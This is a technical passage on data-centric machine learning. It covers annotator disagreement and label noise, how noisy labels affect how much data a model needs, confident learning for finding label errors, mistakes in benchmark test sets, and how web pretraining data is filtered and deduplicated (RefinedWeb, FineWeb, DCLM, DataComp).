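When the instructions are unclear, there is no true label to restore, and the usual measures of accuracy become misleading. Suppose one annotator draws a square of 10 by 10 millimetres around a speck, and another draws one of 14 by 14 with the same centre. The squares share 51% of the area they cover together. A model that draws a 12-by-12 square with the same centre shares 69% with the smaller square and 73% with the larger, so it agrees with each annotator more than they agree with each other, even though it is no better at finding specks.

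Ng gives a similar example from speech recognition in another of his letters, *Data-Centric AI Development*. If transcribers write a hesitation as "um" 70% of the time and "erm" 30% of the time, two of them agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A program that always writes "um" agrees with a transcriber 70% of the time, so it appears to beat human performance.

Adding annotators and taking a majority vote would not settle such a question, because the result would depend on whom the plant happened to hire. Ng advises teams to have several people label the same images, find the ones they disagree on, decide how to treat them, and add the decision to the instructions with pictures of borderline cases and near misses. This makes the labels consistent, but it doesn't ensure that they measure the right thing.

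### What random errors cost

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied a simple kind of random error. There are two classes, and each label has the same probability η, below one half, of being wrong, independently of the others. The learner has a list of possible rules and chooses the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels. Now take a rule that is wrong on a share ε of examples. It disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The total is

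ε(1 − η) + (1 − ε)η = η + ε(1 − 2η)

The gap between the two rules is therefore ε(1 − 2η). Suppose the bad rule is wrong on 10% of examples. If the labels are clean, the correct rule disagrees with none of them and the bad rule with 10%. If 12% of the labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 12% and the bad rule with 19.6%, so the gap narrows from 10 percentage points to 7.6. Chance variation in a measured rate shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so a gap 0.76 times as wide takes 1/0.76², or 1.73, times as many examples to detect. In general, n noisy labels are worth about n(1 − 2η)² clean ones.

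For 500 photographs, this gives:

| Share of wrong labels | Clean photographs that 500 noisy ones are worth | Noisy photographs that 500 clean ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 | 617 |
| 12% | 289 | 866 |
| 20% | 180 | 1,389 |
| 30% | 80 | 3,125 |
| 40% | 20 | 12,500 |

At a 12% error rate, 60 of the plant's 500 photographs have wrong labels. Correcting them is equivalent to adding 366 photographs labelled with the same error rate.

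Ng's rule of thumb for the same case, from his March 2021 talk, is that if 12% of 500 examples have wrong or inconsistent labels, cleaning them up is about as effective as collecting another 500. The formula's estimate is somewhat lower, at 366, and would reach 500 only if 14.6% of the labels were wrong. The two estimates are close, considering that Ng's 12% includes inconsistent labels as well as random errors.

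The formula may also undervalue cleaning every label, because Angluin and Laird's result gives a sufficient number of examples, not the smallest number. With perfect labels, the learner can discard a rule that conflicts with a single example, and the number of examples it needs grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². This is a version of the faster learning that Ng described when pill scratches are labeled with a consistent threshold.

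### Learning from mostly wrong labels

Neural networks can learn even when random labels greatly outnumber correct ones. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added randomly labeled copies of images to correctly labeled training sets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one network still classified 91% of test digits correctly with 100 random labels for every clean one. Only about 11% of its training labels were correct, compared with the 10% expected if all had been random. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a large network reached about 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every clean one.

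A model can tolerate many random label errors because they pull it in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels all pull the same way. The cancelling takes a lot of data. To reach 90% on MNIST with ten random labels per clean one, the network needed 2,000 clean labels, or 22,000 examples in all. With 50 random labels per clean one, it needed 10,000 clean labels and 510,000 examples. These figures fit the inverse-square rule well. With α random labels per clean one, the average label carries 1/(1 + α) as much useful signal as a clean label, so the total number of examples needed should grow as (1 + α)². Scaling up from the first result predicts about 9,300 clean labels for the second, close to the 10,000 needed.

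The experiment kept the number of correct labels the same as the noise increased, so it doesn't show that label errors don't matter, although it is sometimes taken to. In a factory's 500 photographs, every wrong label replaces a right one. Rolnick and colleagues also report that clean labels always did better than noisy ones with the same amount of data.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove a matching theorem in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If label errors are spread evenly over K classes, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows without limit, as long as the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. With only 500 examples, the errors could still greatly reduce accuracy. For other kinds of noise, they conjecture that methods that use the noisy data will do better than methods that ignore it.

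### Errors that do not average out

Wrong labels cancel out only if the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of image. Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured particular wrong labels, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one.

With the oily scratches, the wrong label is always the most common. Suppose they appear in 12% of the photographs and all carry the label "no defect". The overall error rate is 12%, as in the random case, but among oily scratches it is 100%. More photographs only make the model more certain of the wrong answer. With unlimited data and a model that learns the labels perfectly, the two cases end as follows:

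| Errors in 12% of labels | Accuracy against the truth | Accuracy against labels with the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 88% |
| Systematic | 88% | 100% |

If the same people label the test photographs, the system that misses every oily scratch will score 100%, while the system that makes no mistakes will score 88%.

Theorists study the worst case by supposing that an adversary chooses the errors. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that, for a wide range of tasks, no learning algorithm can then guarantee an error rate below the share of corrupted examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes this limit as essentially a lower bound on any algorithm's error. The oily scratches show that an ordinary annotator's habit can be enough to impose the same limit, without an adversary.

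### Finding errors with confident learning

Checking every label by hand is slow, so developers often use a model to choose which ones to check. Cleanlab, the program in DataPerf's speech task, does this by confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) present in *Confident Learning*. It has four steps:

1. Get predictions for photographs that the model has not trained on. The developers split the data into, say, four parts, train on three of them, predict the fourth, and repeat until every photograph has a prediction. A network can memorise wrong labels in its training data, so its predictions on that data might just repeat them.
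2. Set a threshold for each class. It is the average probability that the model gives to the class among the photographs that carry its label.
3. Count the given labels against the likely true ones. For each photograph, the program takes the classes whose probabilities reach their thresholds and picks the most probable. Photographs that reach no threshold stay out of the count.
4. Scale the counts to the full number of photographs with each given label, then remove the suspected errors or send them to people for relabelling. The original method removes them and gives more weight in training to classes that have lost examples.

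Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for "no defect" and 0.6 for "scratch", because the model predicts scratches with less confidence. A photograph labeled "scratch" gets a probability of 0.55 for "no defect" and 0.45 for "scratch". Confident learning leaves it out of the count because neither probability reaches its threshold, whereas a method that always chose the more probable class would treat the label as an error. A photograph labeled "no defect" with a probability of 0.65 for "scratch" counts as a likely error.

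For 1,000 photographs, the count might be:

| Given label | Likely "no defect" | Likely "scratch" | No threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No defect" (900) | 760 | 40 | 100 |
| "Scratch" (100) | 8 | 72 | 20 |

Scaling up the 40 to 45 and the 8 to 10 gives about 55 labels, or 5.5%, that are probably wrong. Most of these errors are on photographs that show scratches. Of an estimated 135 such photographs, 45, or a third, are labeled "no defect".

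Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true class. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of labeled photographs, annotators are more likely to label a leopard "jaguar" than "bathtub", and the method can handle that. It has more trouble when errors depend on the particular photograph. For example, if annotators pass every oily scratch, a model trained on three-quarters of their labels learns to pass them too, so its predictions match the wrong labels in the remaining quarter and the errors go undetected.

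Northcutt and colleagues tested the method by changing labels in CIFAR-10. With 20% of the training labels wrong, removing the suspected errors raised accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%. With 40% wrong, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 86.7%, and with 70% wrong, it rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%. The MIT course cites this comparison. In the 20% case, the program found 86% of the errors, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Out of 1,000 examples, it would remove 172 wrong labels and about 85 correct ones, reducing the error rate from 20% to just under 4%.

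Using confident learning to remove suspected errors from ImageNet's original labels improved accuracy only moderately. People who checked 500 of the flagged images found some problem with 58% of them, but the problems included overlapping classes, such as "tub" and "bathtub", and photographs of several objects. In a set of Amazon product reviews, the method handled sarcasm poorly and classified a one-star complaint about "more generic r&b" as praise. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning identifies in CIFAR-10 do not match those that people recognise. These results suggest using the method to choose which examples people check first, rather than to delete examples automatically.

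### Errors in test sets

Researchers have mostly studied wrong labels in training data, but errors in a test set can lead a team to choose the wrong model. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used confident learning to flag suspect labels and showed each one to five online workers. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged labels. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

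On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 2.9% for the IMDB film reviews, 5.8% for ImageNet and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. Confident learning saved a lot of checking but flagged many correct labels, especially in clean datasets. In CIFAR-10, it flagged 275 labels, and the workers' votes confirmed only 54 of them as errors.

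The ImageNet figure of 5.8% covers several kinds of problem. Of the 2,916 errors, 1,428 had a clear replacement label. In the others, the workers saw both suggested objects, saw neither, or could not agree. Experts later examined a smaller sample and found problems with 16% of the images that the program had not flagged, which brings the estimate for ImageNet close to 20%. But they saw a single clearly better label in only 3.2% of these images. Much of the 20% comes from ImageNet's rule that every photograph has exactly one label, a problem that better annotators could not have fixed.

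Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. The order changed dramatically only on the images whose wrong labels had a clear replacement. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on these images under the original labels but 29th under the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some reversal is to be expected, because a prediction can't match both the old label and the new one. But the larger models had also reproduced more of the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that small models are less able to learn the patterns in these mistakes, or that researchers had chosen the newer designs for their scores on the faulty labels, but they don't settle which explanation is right.

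"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" describes an experiment that removed correctly labeled images from the ImageNet test set to raise the share of mislabeled ones. When that share rose from 2.9% to 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. The paper concludes that smaller models may be the better choice where labels are noisy. That goes further than the experiment, because all the models had trained on the same ImageNet labels and only the test set changed. A factory with noisier training labels would have to train both models on them to find out which works better.

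Newer benchmarks have errors too. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions for language models. It estimated that about 29% of the official answers to the text-only questions conflicted with published research. If those answers are all wrong, a model that answered every one of these questions correctly would score about 71% on them, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of the errors.

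### When automatic cleaning fails

*CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) tested data cleaning on 14 tables of real data with seven standard models, none of them deep networks. The researchers had only one dataset with real label errors, so they made versions of four others with added errors by changing 5% of the labels in some or all classes. Cleanlab then corrected the labels automatically. The researchers repeated each comparison on 20 random splits and checked whether the difference was statistically significant.

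Cleaning the training labels improved the model in 19% of 91 tests, made no significant difference in 59%, and made the model worse in 22%. The formula for random errors helps explain why so little changed. With 5% of labels wrong, even perfect cleaning helps only about as much as adding 23% more data, and many datasets are already large enough for that to make little difference. A program that also changes correct labels can easily do more harm than good. On the clothing dataset, the one with real errors, people's corrections produced a better model than Cleanlab's did.

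In another 91 tests, the researchers cleaned only the test labels and left the model unchanged. The measured score rose in 75% of them. The overall result for label cleaning, positive in 47% of tests, combines these tests with the ones on training labels, so most of the apparent benefit comes from scoring the same model against different answers. The steel plant's figures may also reflect changes to the test labels rather than a better model.

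### When repair pays

Correcting random errors has much the same effect as adding data, so it helps a team whose model would improve with more examples. The team can roughly check this by training on a random half of its photographs. If accuracy hardly drops, correcting 12% of the labels probably won't raise it much either, because that has less effect than doubling the dataset, and extra examples usually help less as a dataset grows.

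If more data would help, the choice depends on cost. Suppose a person has to check every photograph to find the errors. By the formula, checking is cheaper than collecting new photographs if each check costs less than 1/(1 − 2η)² − 1 times as much as a new labeled photograph. This limit is 23% of the price of a new photograph when 5% of the labels are wrong, 73% when 12% are wrong, and 178% when 20% are wrong. A factory that has made only 50 defective phones cannot buy more examples, so checking all 50 labels is an easy decision. Ng says that with 1,000 examples, consistent labeling is the first thing he checks, and that a million labels are much harder to revise.

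Systematic errors are worth repairing in a dataset of any size, because more data from the same annotators will contain them too. To find them, a team needs to carefully relabel a random sample of photographs, including ones that no program has flagged. The test set is a sensible place to begin, because it is usually much smaller than the training set and because the team cannot tell whether any other repair has worked until the test labels are right.

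## Filtering and deduplicating web data

The web text used in pretraining has no labels to correct, so developers improve it mainly by using programs to choose which pages to keep. DCLM-Pool, the largest public collection when it appeared in 2024, contains 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. The best-controlled experiments in data-centric machine learning have also used web text, because researchers can filter the same pages in several ways and train an identical model on each result.

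### From web page to training text

Suppose a page on a hobby site has 500 words of instructions for removing rust from a chisel, surrounded by a menu, some advertisements and a line that reads "3 likes". *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes the series of programs such a page has to pass, and later open datasets reuse many of its steps.

The first program checks only a page's address. It drops pages from a list of 4.6 million domains, most of them fraudulent or adult sites, and pages whose addresses contain certain words. Penedo and colleagues found that the usual blocklists also covered popular blogging platforms, and that simple word rules easily block medical and legal pages. If the chisel page is on a blocked blogging platform, the first program removes it before any other program processes the instructions.

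The second program extracts the text. Common Crawl offers plain text, but it includes menus and advertisements, so most recent pipelines try to extract the main content from the page's code instead. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, tested this step alone by training the same model on text from three extractors and scoring it on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model scored 20.7 on average with Common Crawl's own text, and 24.1 and 24.5 with text from the other two extractors. The choice of extractor also affects how much text is left. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, a newer pipeline, compared those two extractors on 10,000 crawl files. The stricter one, trafilatura, produced a better model but took seven times as long and yielded 35.5 billion English tokens instead of 54.6 billion.

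Next, a small classifier uses short sequences of letters to score how likely the page is to be in English, and the pipeline keeps the page if the score is at least 0.65. Simple rules then filter out junk. One rule removes pages in which too many lines, paragraphs or phrases repeat. Another requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the", "of" and "with", because lists of keywords tend to lack them. RefinedWeb also deletes individual lines like "3 likes", and drops the whole page if this removes more than 5% of it.

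*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face used experiments to choose some of the filtering rules for FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. The team compared two versions of one crawl, one better for training than the other, on more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, and set a threshold wherever the two clearly differed. This gave 16 candidate rules, and the team kept the three that most improved a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One of the three drops pages on which at most 12% of the lines end in punctuation. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The team rejected an older rule, which deletes every line without final punctuation, because it would have removed around 30% of the text, although it helped more than any other older rule on one test.

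The share of pages that a filtering step removes depends on which steps ran before it. RefinedWeb filters by language early, which removes about half of all documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline that applies the English filter after the other rules. There it removes only 2.4% of the pool, presumably because rules written for English have already rejected most pages in other languages. About 15% of the documents remain after filtering.

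### Finding near-duplicates

Common Crawl may contain many copies of the chisel page, because websites copy each other and the crawler revisits the same addresses. A program that looks for identical pages misses copies in which a name or a date has changed. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two flight advertisements that differ only in the cities, the months and the number of flights.

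MinHash, the usual method for finding such pairs, works as follows:

1. The program breaks each page into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity s of two pages is the number of different runs they share, divided by the number that occur in either. A 500-word page has 496 runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 491 of 501 runs, and s is 0.98.
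2. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The program stores only the smallest number on each page.
3. Every run in the two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number. The pages have the same minimum if that run occurs in both of them, and the probability of this is s.
4. The program repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the minimums into groups. It treats two pages as duplicates if all the numbers in at least one group agree.

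With r groups of b numbers, the chance that the program matches two pages is 1 − (1 − sᵇ)ʳ. FineWeb uses 14 groups of 8, and Lee and colleagues used 450 groups of 20:

| Similarity of the two pages | Chance of a match, 14 groups of 8 | Chance of a match, 450 groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The larger setting separates copies from merely similar pages more sharply, but it stores 9,000 numbers per page instead of 112. Grouping the numbers also saves time, because the program can look up pages that share a group instead of comparing every pair. It then clusters matching pages and keeps one from each cluster.

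Lee and colleagues also removed repeated passages from pages that were otherwise different. Their program sorts every position in the dataset in dictionary order by the text that follows it, so identical passages end up next to each other. It deletes repeats of 50 tokens or more.

### Duplicates and memorisation

Lee and colleagues examined four well-known datasets, most of which their makers had already tried to deduplicate. Near-duplicates made up 0.4% of the Wikipedia pages, 3% of C4 (a cleaned version of Common Crawl), and nearly 14% of RealNews (a collection of news articles). One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times in C4's training data and 61 times in its validation set, the text held back for testing. 4.6% of C4's validation examples had a near-copy in the training data, so a model could score well on those examples from memory.

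The team then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without the duplicates. When the model trained with duplicates wrote without a prompt, more than 1% of its tokens were in passages copied word for word from the training data. Removing duplicates cut this share about tenfold. The models trained without duplicates predicted new text at least as well, and training on the smaller dataset took less compute. Accuracy scores do not measure the benefit of less copying, which matters because memorised text can include private details such as phone numbers. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed the reduction but noted that no method catches every copy at this scale, partly because duplicates can reasonably be defined in different ways.

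Removing more duplicates isn't always better. FineWeb draws on 96 crawls of the web, and Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all of them, working from the newest to the oldest. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained with the duplicates. In a crawl from 2013, the 10% they had kept was worse for training than the 90% they had removed, and contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. When they instead removed duplicates only within each crawl, they kept 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on this data matched one trained on RefinedWeb.

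This is probably because useful pages stay online for years. The chisel page might turn up in 40 crawls, while a spam page turns up in one and then disappears. Removing duplicates across all the crawls leaves one copy of each, so spam makes up a larger share of the dataset. Deduplicating within each crawl keeps all 40 copies of the chisel page. Repetition can improve the balance of a dataset, as with the oversampling that Jarrahi and colleagues recommend.

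### Choosing pages by quality

Many pages that pass all these rules are still dull or badly written, so the DCLM pipeline, which Li and colleagues developed for DataComp-LM, ends with a quality classifier. The classifier's trusted collection combines popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms with OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers. The classifier is fast and simple. It scores each document by its words and pairs of words, and the pipeline keeps the 10% with the highest scores. The chisel page has a good chance of being kept because it reads like an answer to a question.

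The team compared seven ways of selecting pages by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the pages each one kept. Without any selection, the average score on the 22 tests was 27.5. The simple classifier raised it to 30.2, and a language model that judged whether each page was helpful raised it to 28.6. Keeping the pages that other pages were most likely to link to lowered it to 26.1. The choice of trusted texts mattered more than the type of classifier. In a larger model, using the questions and answers as the trusted texts gave a score of 41.0, while using Wikipedia gave 35.7.

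FineWeb-Edu is a selection of 1.3 trillion tokens from FineWeb, chosen for educational value. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a large open model, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 by their value to school pupils, so that the ratings wouldn't favor research abstracts. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, which took less compute than running Llama 3 on every page, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. Training the same model on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 33% to 37%. On the science questions in ARC, accuracy rose from 46% to 57%.

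The selection that produced these gains also contains less text about business, law, entertainment and travel. The model trained on it was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting most broad web text, Reddit posts, and tweets in African American English.

In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually choose trusted texts by judgement and learn only after an expensive training run whether they chose well. They instead test candidate texts on a 1-billion-parameter model that has almost finished training. They train it on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the candidate texts, and see whether its scores improve. This takes about 110 hours of computing on one high-end chip, against 1,200 for training a model from scratch. Texts that pass become examples for a simple classifier, which selected about 1 trillion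 English and 120 billion Chinese tokens. Retraining the classifier on its own selections helped once at most, and sometimes made the resulting language model worse.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with small tests. On the HellaSwag benchmark, FineWeb-Edu beat the full FineWeb after 8 billion tokens of training, but after 380 billion, FineWeb was ahead there and on several other benchmarks.

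### Mixing sources

Developers often finish by combining the filtered web pages with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code. Penedo and colleagues showed with RefinedWeb that this was less necessary than most researchers believed. With the same amount of compute, models trained only on filtered web pages did better than public models trained on the Pile, a collection that drew only 18% of its text from web pages.

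Li and colleagues tested mixing by replacing a third of the web text with such sources. The average score rose by 2.2 points with C4 and 1.4 with RefinedWeb, but fell by 1.2 with the finished DCLM dataset. When the web pages are already good, other text may replace more useful pages. This result depends on the tests, which mostly measured language understanding. For their final model, the team added collections of code and mathematics to make it useful for those tasks too.

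### How much is left

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool and measured how much of it different filters keep:

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English filter alone | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Common-word rule alone | 50.4% | 338 million |
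| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

If the first three filters worked independently, they would keep 6.4% of the text. The RefinedWeb rules include these three filters and others, yet keep twice as much, so the filters must reject many of the same pages. Deduplication and the quality classifier then remove five-sixths of what is left. Mohri and colleagues used the sample to show that, with enough compute, training on the unfiltered text produces the best model (covered in a later section).

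### DataComp

The first large experiment of this kind used images. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) provides 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl, with unsafe material and near-copies of test images removed. Contestants choose a subset, and the organisers' code trains a CLIP model on it. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and can then classify a new image by picking the label that fits it best. The architecture, the settings and the number of examples seen in training are fixed, so every dataset gets the same compute. If a contestant keeps a tenth of the images, the model trains on each one ten times. The score is an average over 38 tests.

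Gadre and colleagues ran more than 300 experiments at four scales. At the largest scale, they compared the full pool with three filters. The first was the recipe used to make the LAION-2B dataset. The second kept the 30% of images that best matched their captions, as scored by an older CLIP model. The third also required images to resemble those in ImageNet.

| Filter | Share kept | ImageNet | VTAB (varied image tasks) | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
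|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 72.3 | 61.1 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION-2B recipe | 10% | 75.5 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Caption match | 30% | 76.4 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Caption match and ImageNet-like | 11% | 79.2 | 65.2 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

The best filter selected images that resembled those in ImageNet, which partly explains its gain of 6.9 points on ImageNet. It also improved retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption, by 3.9 points, although it was not designed to do so. But at the second-largest scale, a cruder filter that kept captions containing the names of ImageNet categories raised the ImageNet score from 45.9 to 56.1 and lowered the retrieval score from 41.9 to 35.2.

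DataComp allows a rare comparison between better data and a bigger model. A CLIP model trained on LAION-2B scored 73.1 on ImageNet. A larger model, trained on the same data with nine times the compute, scored 78.5. The first model scored 79.2 when trained on the best DataComp selection, with no extra compute. Better data therefore raised the ImageNet score slightly more than a much larger model did, although the selection favoured that test. Smaller networks also did better on the new data, so the advantage didn't depend on one architecture.

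### DataComp-LM

Li and colleagues built the equivalent contest for language models. Contestants filter a random part of DCLM-Pool or mix it with other sources, and standard code trains a model of between 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters on the result. The contest has 53 tests, but the team relied heavily on 22 of them, called Core, which give steady results even for small models. In 416 experiments of their own, they found that datasets ranked in much the same order whether the models trained on them were small or large. The correlation with results from the 6.9-billion-parameter model was 0.84 for the smallest models and 0.98 for the second-largest size.

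The following scores are for models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens. The last column can be calculated from the other two because the 22 Core tests are among the 53 tests.

| Training data | 22 Core tests | All 53 tests | Other 31 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 | 18.0 | 6.5 |
| Dolma | 35.0 | 18.4 | 6.6 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 | 18.2 | 6.1 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
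| RefinedWeb rules and quality classifier | 41.0 | 21.4 | 7.5 |

With the model and compute fixed, the choice of data changed the Core score by nearly seven points. RefinedWeb's rules also improved scores somewhat on the other 31 tests, but the classifier did not. The team may have fitted the classifier to Core, or the other tests may have been too hard for models of this size, which scored only a little above guessing on them. Results from the finished DCLM dataset support the second explanation. When the team trained the same model for twice as long, it scored 48.9 on Core with DCLM data and 41.9 with FineWeb-Edu. On the other 31 tests, the scores work out to about 19.7 and 12.2, so the lead was as large there as on Core.

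Leaked test questions don't explain the results either. When the team removed matching MMLU questions from the training text, accuracy rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

The best-known result from DataComp-LM comes from a less controlled comparison. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train. But Meta used its own training recipe for Llama 3, and Li and colleagues changed theirs for this run, adding mathematics near the end and averaging two versions of the model. Better data probably explains much of the reduction in compute, but the comparison can't show how much.

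These two contests were the strongest support for data-centric work in 2023 and 2024. They involve far more tests than the steel plant example and far more experiments than the Roman numerals contest, and their data is public. Like the earlier contests, they mostly don't show what the same effort on the model would have achieved. *TBDFiltering* (2026) also supports data-centric work. It reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection from the same web datasets.

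### Tuning the data to the test

Developers keep the filters that raise benchmark scores, so a filter can end up selecting text that resembles the benchmarks. Researchers at Apple did this on purpose in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). Their method, BETR, ranks web pages by their similarity to practice questions from chosen benchmarks. When they targeted the ten benchmarks they used for scoring, models trained on the DCLM dataset needed 2.1 times as much compute to reach the same score as models trained on BETR's selection. However, this targeting weakened the BETR models' broader abilities. When the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, the BETR models still matched or beat the DCLM models on the original ten. Text that helps with a wide range of tests seems to help with new ones too, while a narrow target is riskier.

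Gowtham and colleagues presented FLUX, a pipeline for filtering web data, in March 2026. They work at BluBridge, the company that developed it, so they were testing their own product. FLUX deletes bad lines from pages that other pipelines would reject entirely, so it keeps more text. It then keeps a page if either of two classifiers passes it. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens, averaged 51.9% on nine benchmarks with FLUX data, 50.5% with DCLM and 48.8% with FineWeb. The FLUX model reached the DCLM model's final score with 34.4% less training compute.

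One of the two classifiers is DCLM's. The team built the other with BETR, using practice questions from all nine benchmarks in the comparison, and chose the cut-offs by scores on the same benchmarks, so the comparison included no held-out test. The best evidence for the rest of the pipeline comes from versions without the classifiers. A model with 530 million parameters scored about one point higher when trained on data filtered with FLUX's rules than with DCLM's or FineWeb's. With 1 billion parameters, FLUX's rules led FineWeb's by 48.5% to 48.1%, and almost all of that difference came from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA. The rules may be a little better, but the 34.4% saving depends on a filter tuned to the benchmarks used in the comparison.

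*20/20 Vision Language Models* (May 2026) separates the two kinds of test more carefully. Vision-language models answer questions about images. The paper comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and was testing its own pipeline. One of DataComp-LM's many authors also worked there. The company started with about 10 million public examples, removed duplicates and poor examples, changed the mixture, and added machine-written data, some of it for particular tasks. It then trained the same model three times each on the original and the curated data, using the same recipe and compute.

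The 2-billion-parameter model's average score on 20 public benchmarks rose from 53.8% to 65.5%. The average gain was 15.4 points on the eleven benchmarks that had influenced the curation and 7.2 points on the nine that had not, all of which improved. Among those nine, scores rose by 5.2 points on a test of recognising brands in product photographs and by 3.1 points on a test that requires comparing several images, although every training example had only one image.

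More than half of the overall gain came from four tests of grounding, the ability to locate an object that a phrase describes. Scores on these rose by about 34 points on average, compared with about 6 points on the other 16 benchmarks. Excluding grounding, the benchmarks that had influenced the curation improved by only 4.8 points, less than the nine that had not. So apart from grounding, there is little sign that the company tuned its data to the tests. However, the company itself decided which benchmarks counted as outside ones, and some of those test similar skills to the benchmarks it had used.

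In the study, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the new data averaged 61.9% on the 20 benchmarks, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the old data averaged 54.7% and used about four times as much compute. Training the larger model on the new data improved its score by 14 points.

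## How much of language models' progress came from data

The DataComp contests show that better data can save a lot of compute, but they don't show whether better recipes have saved as much. To compare the two, researchers have to measure both in the same unit, usually compute.

### Compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is how many times less compute a new method needs to match an old one's score. Suppose a team keeps its recipe, trains models at several budgets on an old dataset and a new one, and gets these scores:

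| Compute (FLOP) | Score with old data | Score with new data |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 40 | 46 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 44 | 50 |
| 10¹⁹ | 50 | 56 |

A score of 50 takes 10¹⁹ FLOP with the old data and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ with the new, so the multiplier is 4. On a graph of score against compute, the multiplier is the horizontal distance between the two curves. Calculating it from the vertical distance, 6 points here, also requires knowing how much the score rises with compute. In this example, ten times the compute adds 10 points. If it added only 6, the same 6-point gain would give a multiplier of 10, and errors in the scores would affect the multiplier more.

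These two curves are parallel, so the multiplier is 4 at every score, but real curves often converge or spread apart. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, an architecture that uses only part of the model for each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A multiplier measured on small models can therefore be badly wrong for large ones.

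### Seven recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment that varied both data and recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe and one public dataset, then trained models using combinations of the two. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, which has a better training procedure, a newer way of encoding word order and several changes that keep training stable. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which uses a much more elaborate filter.

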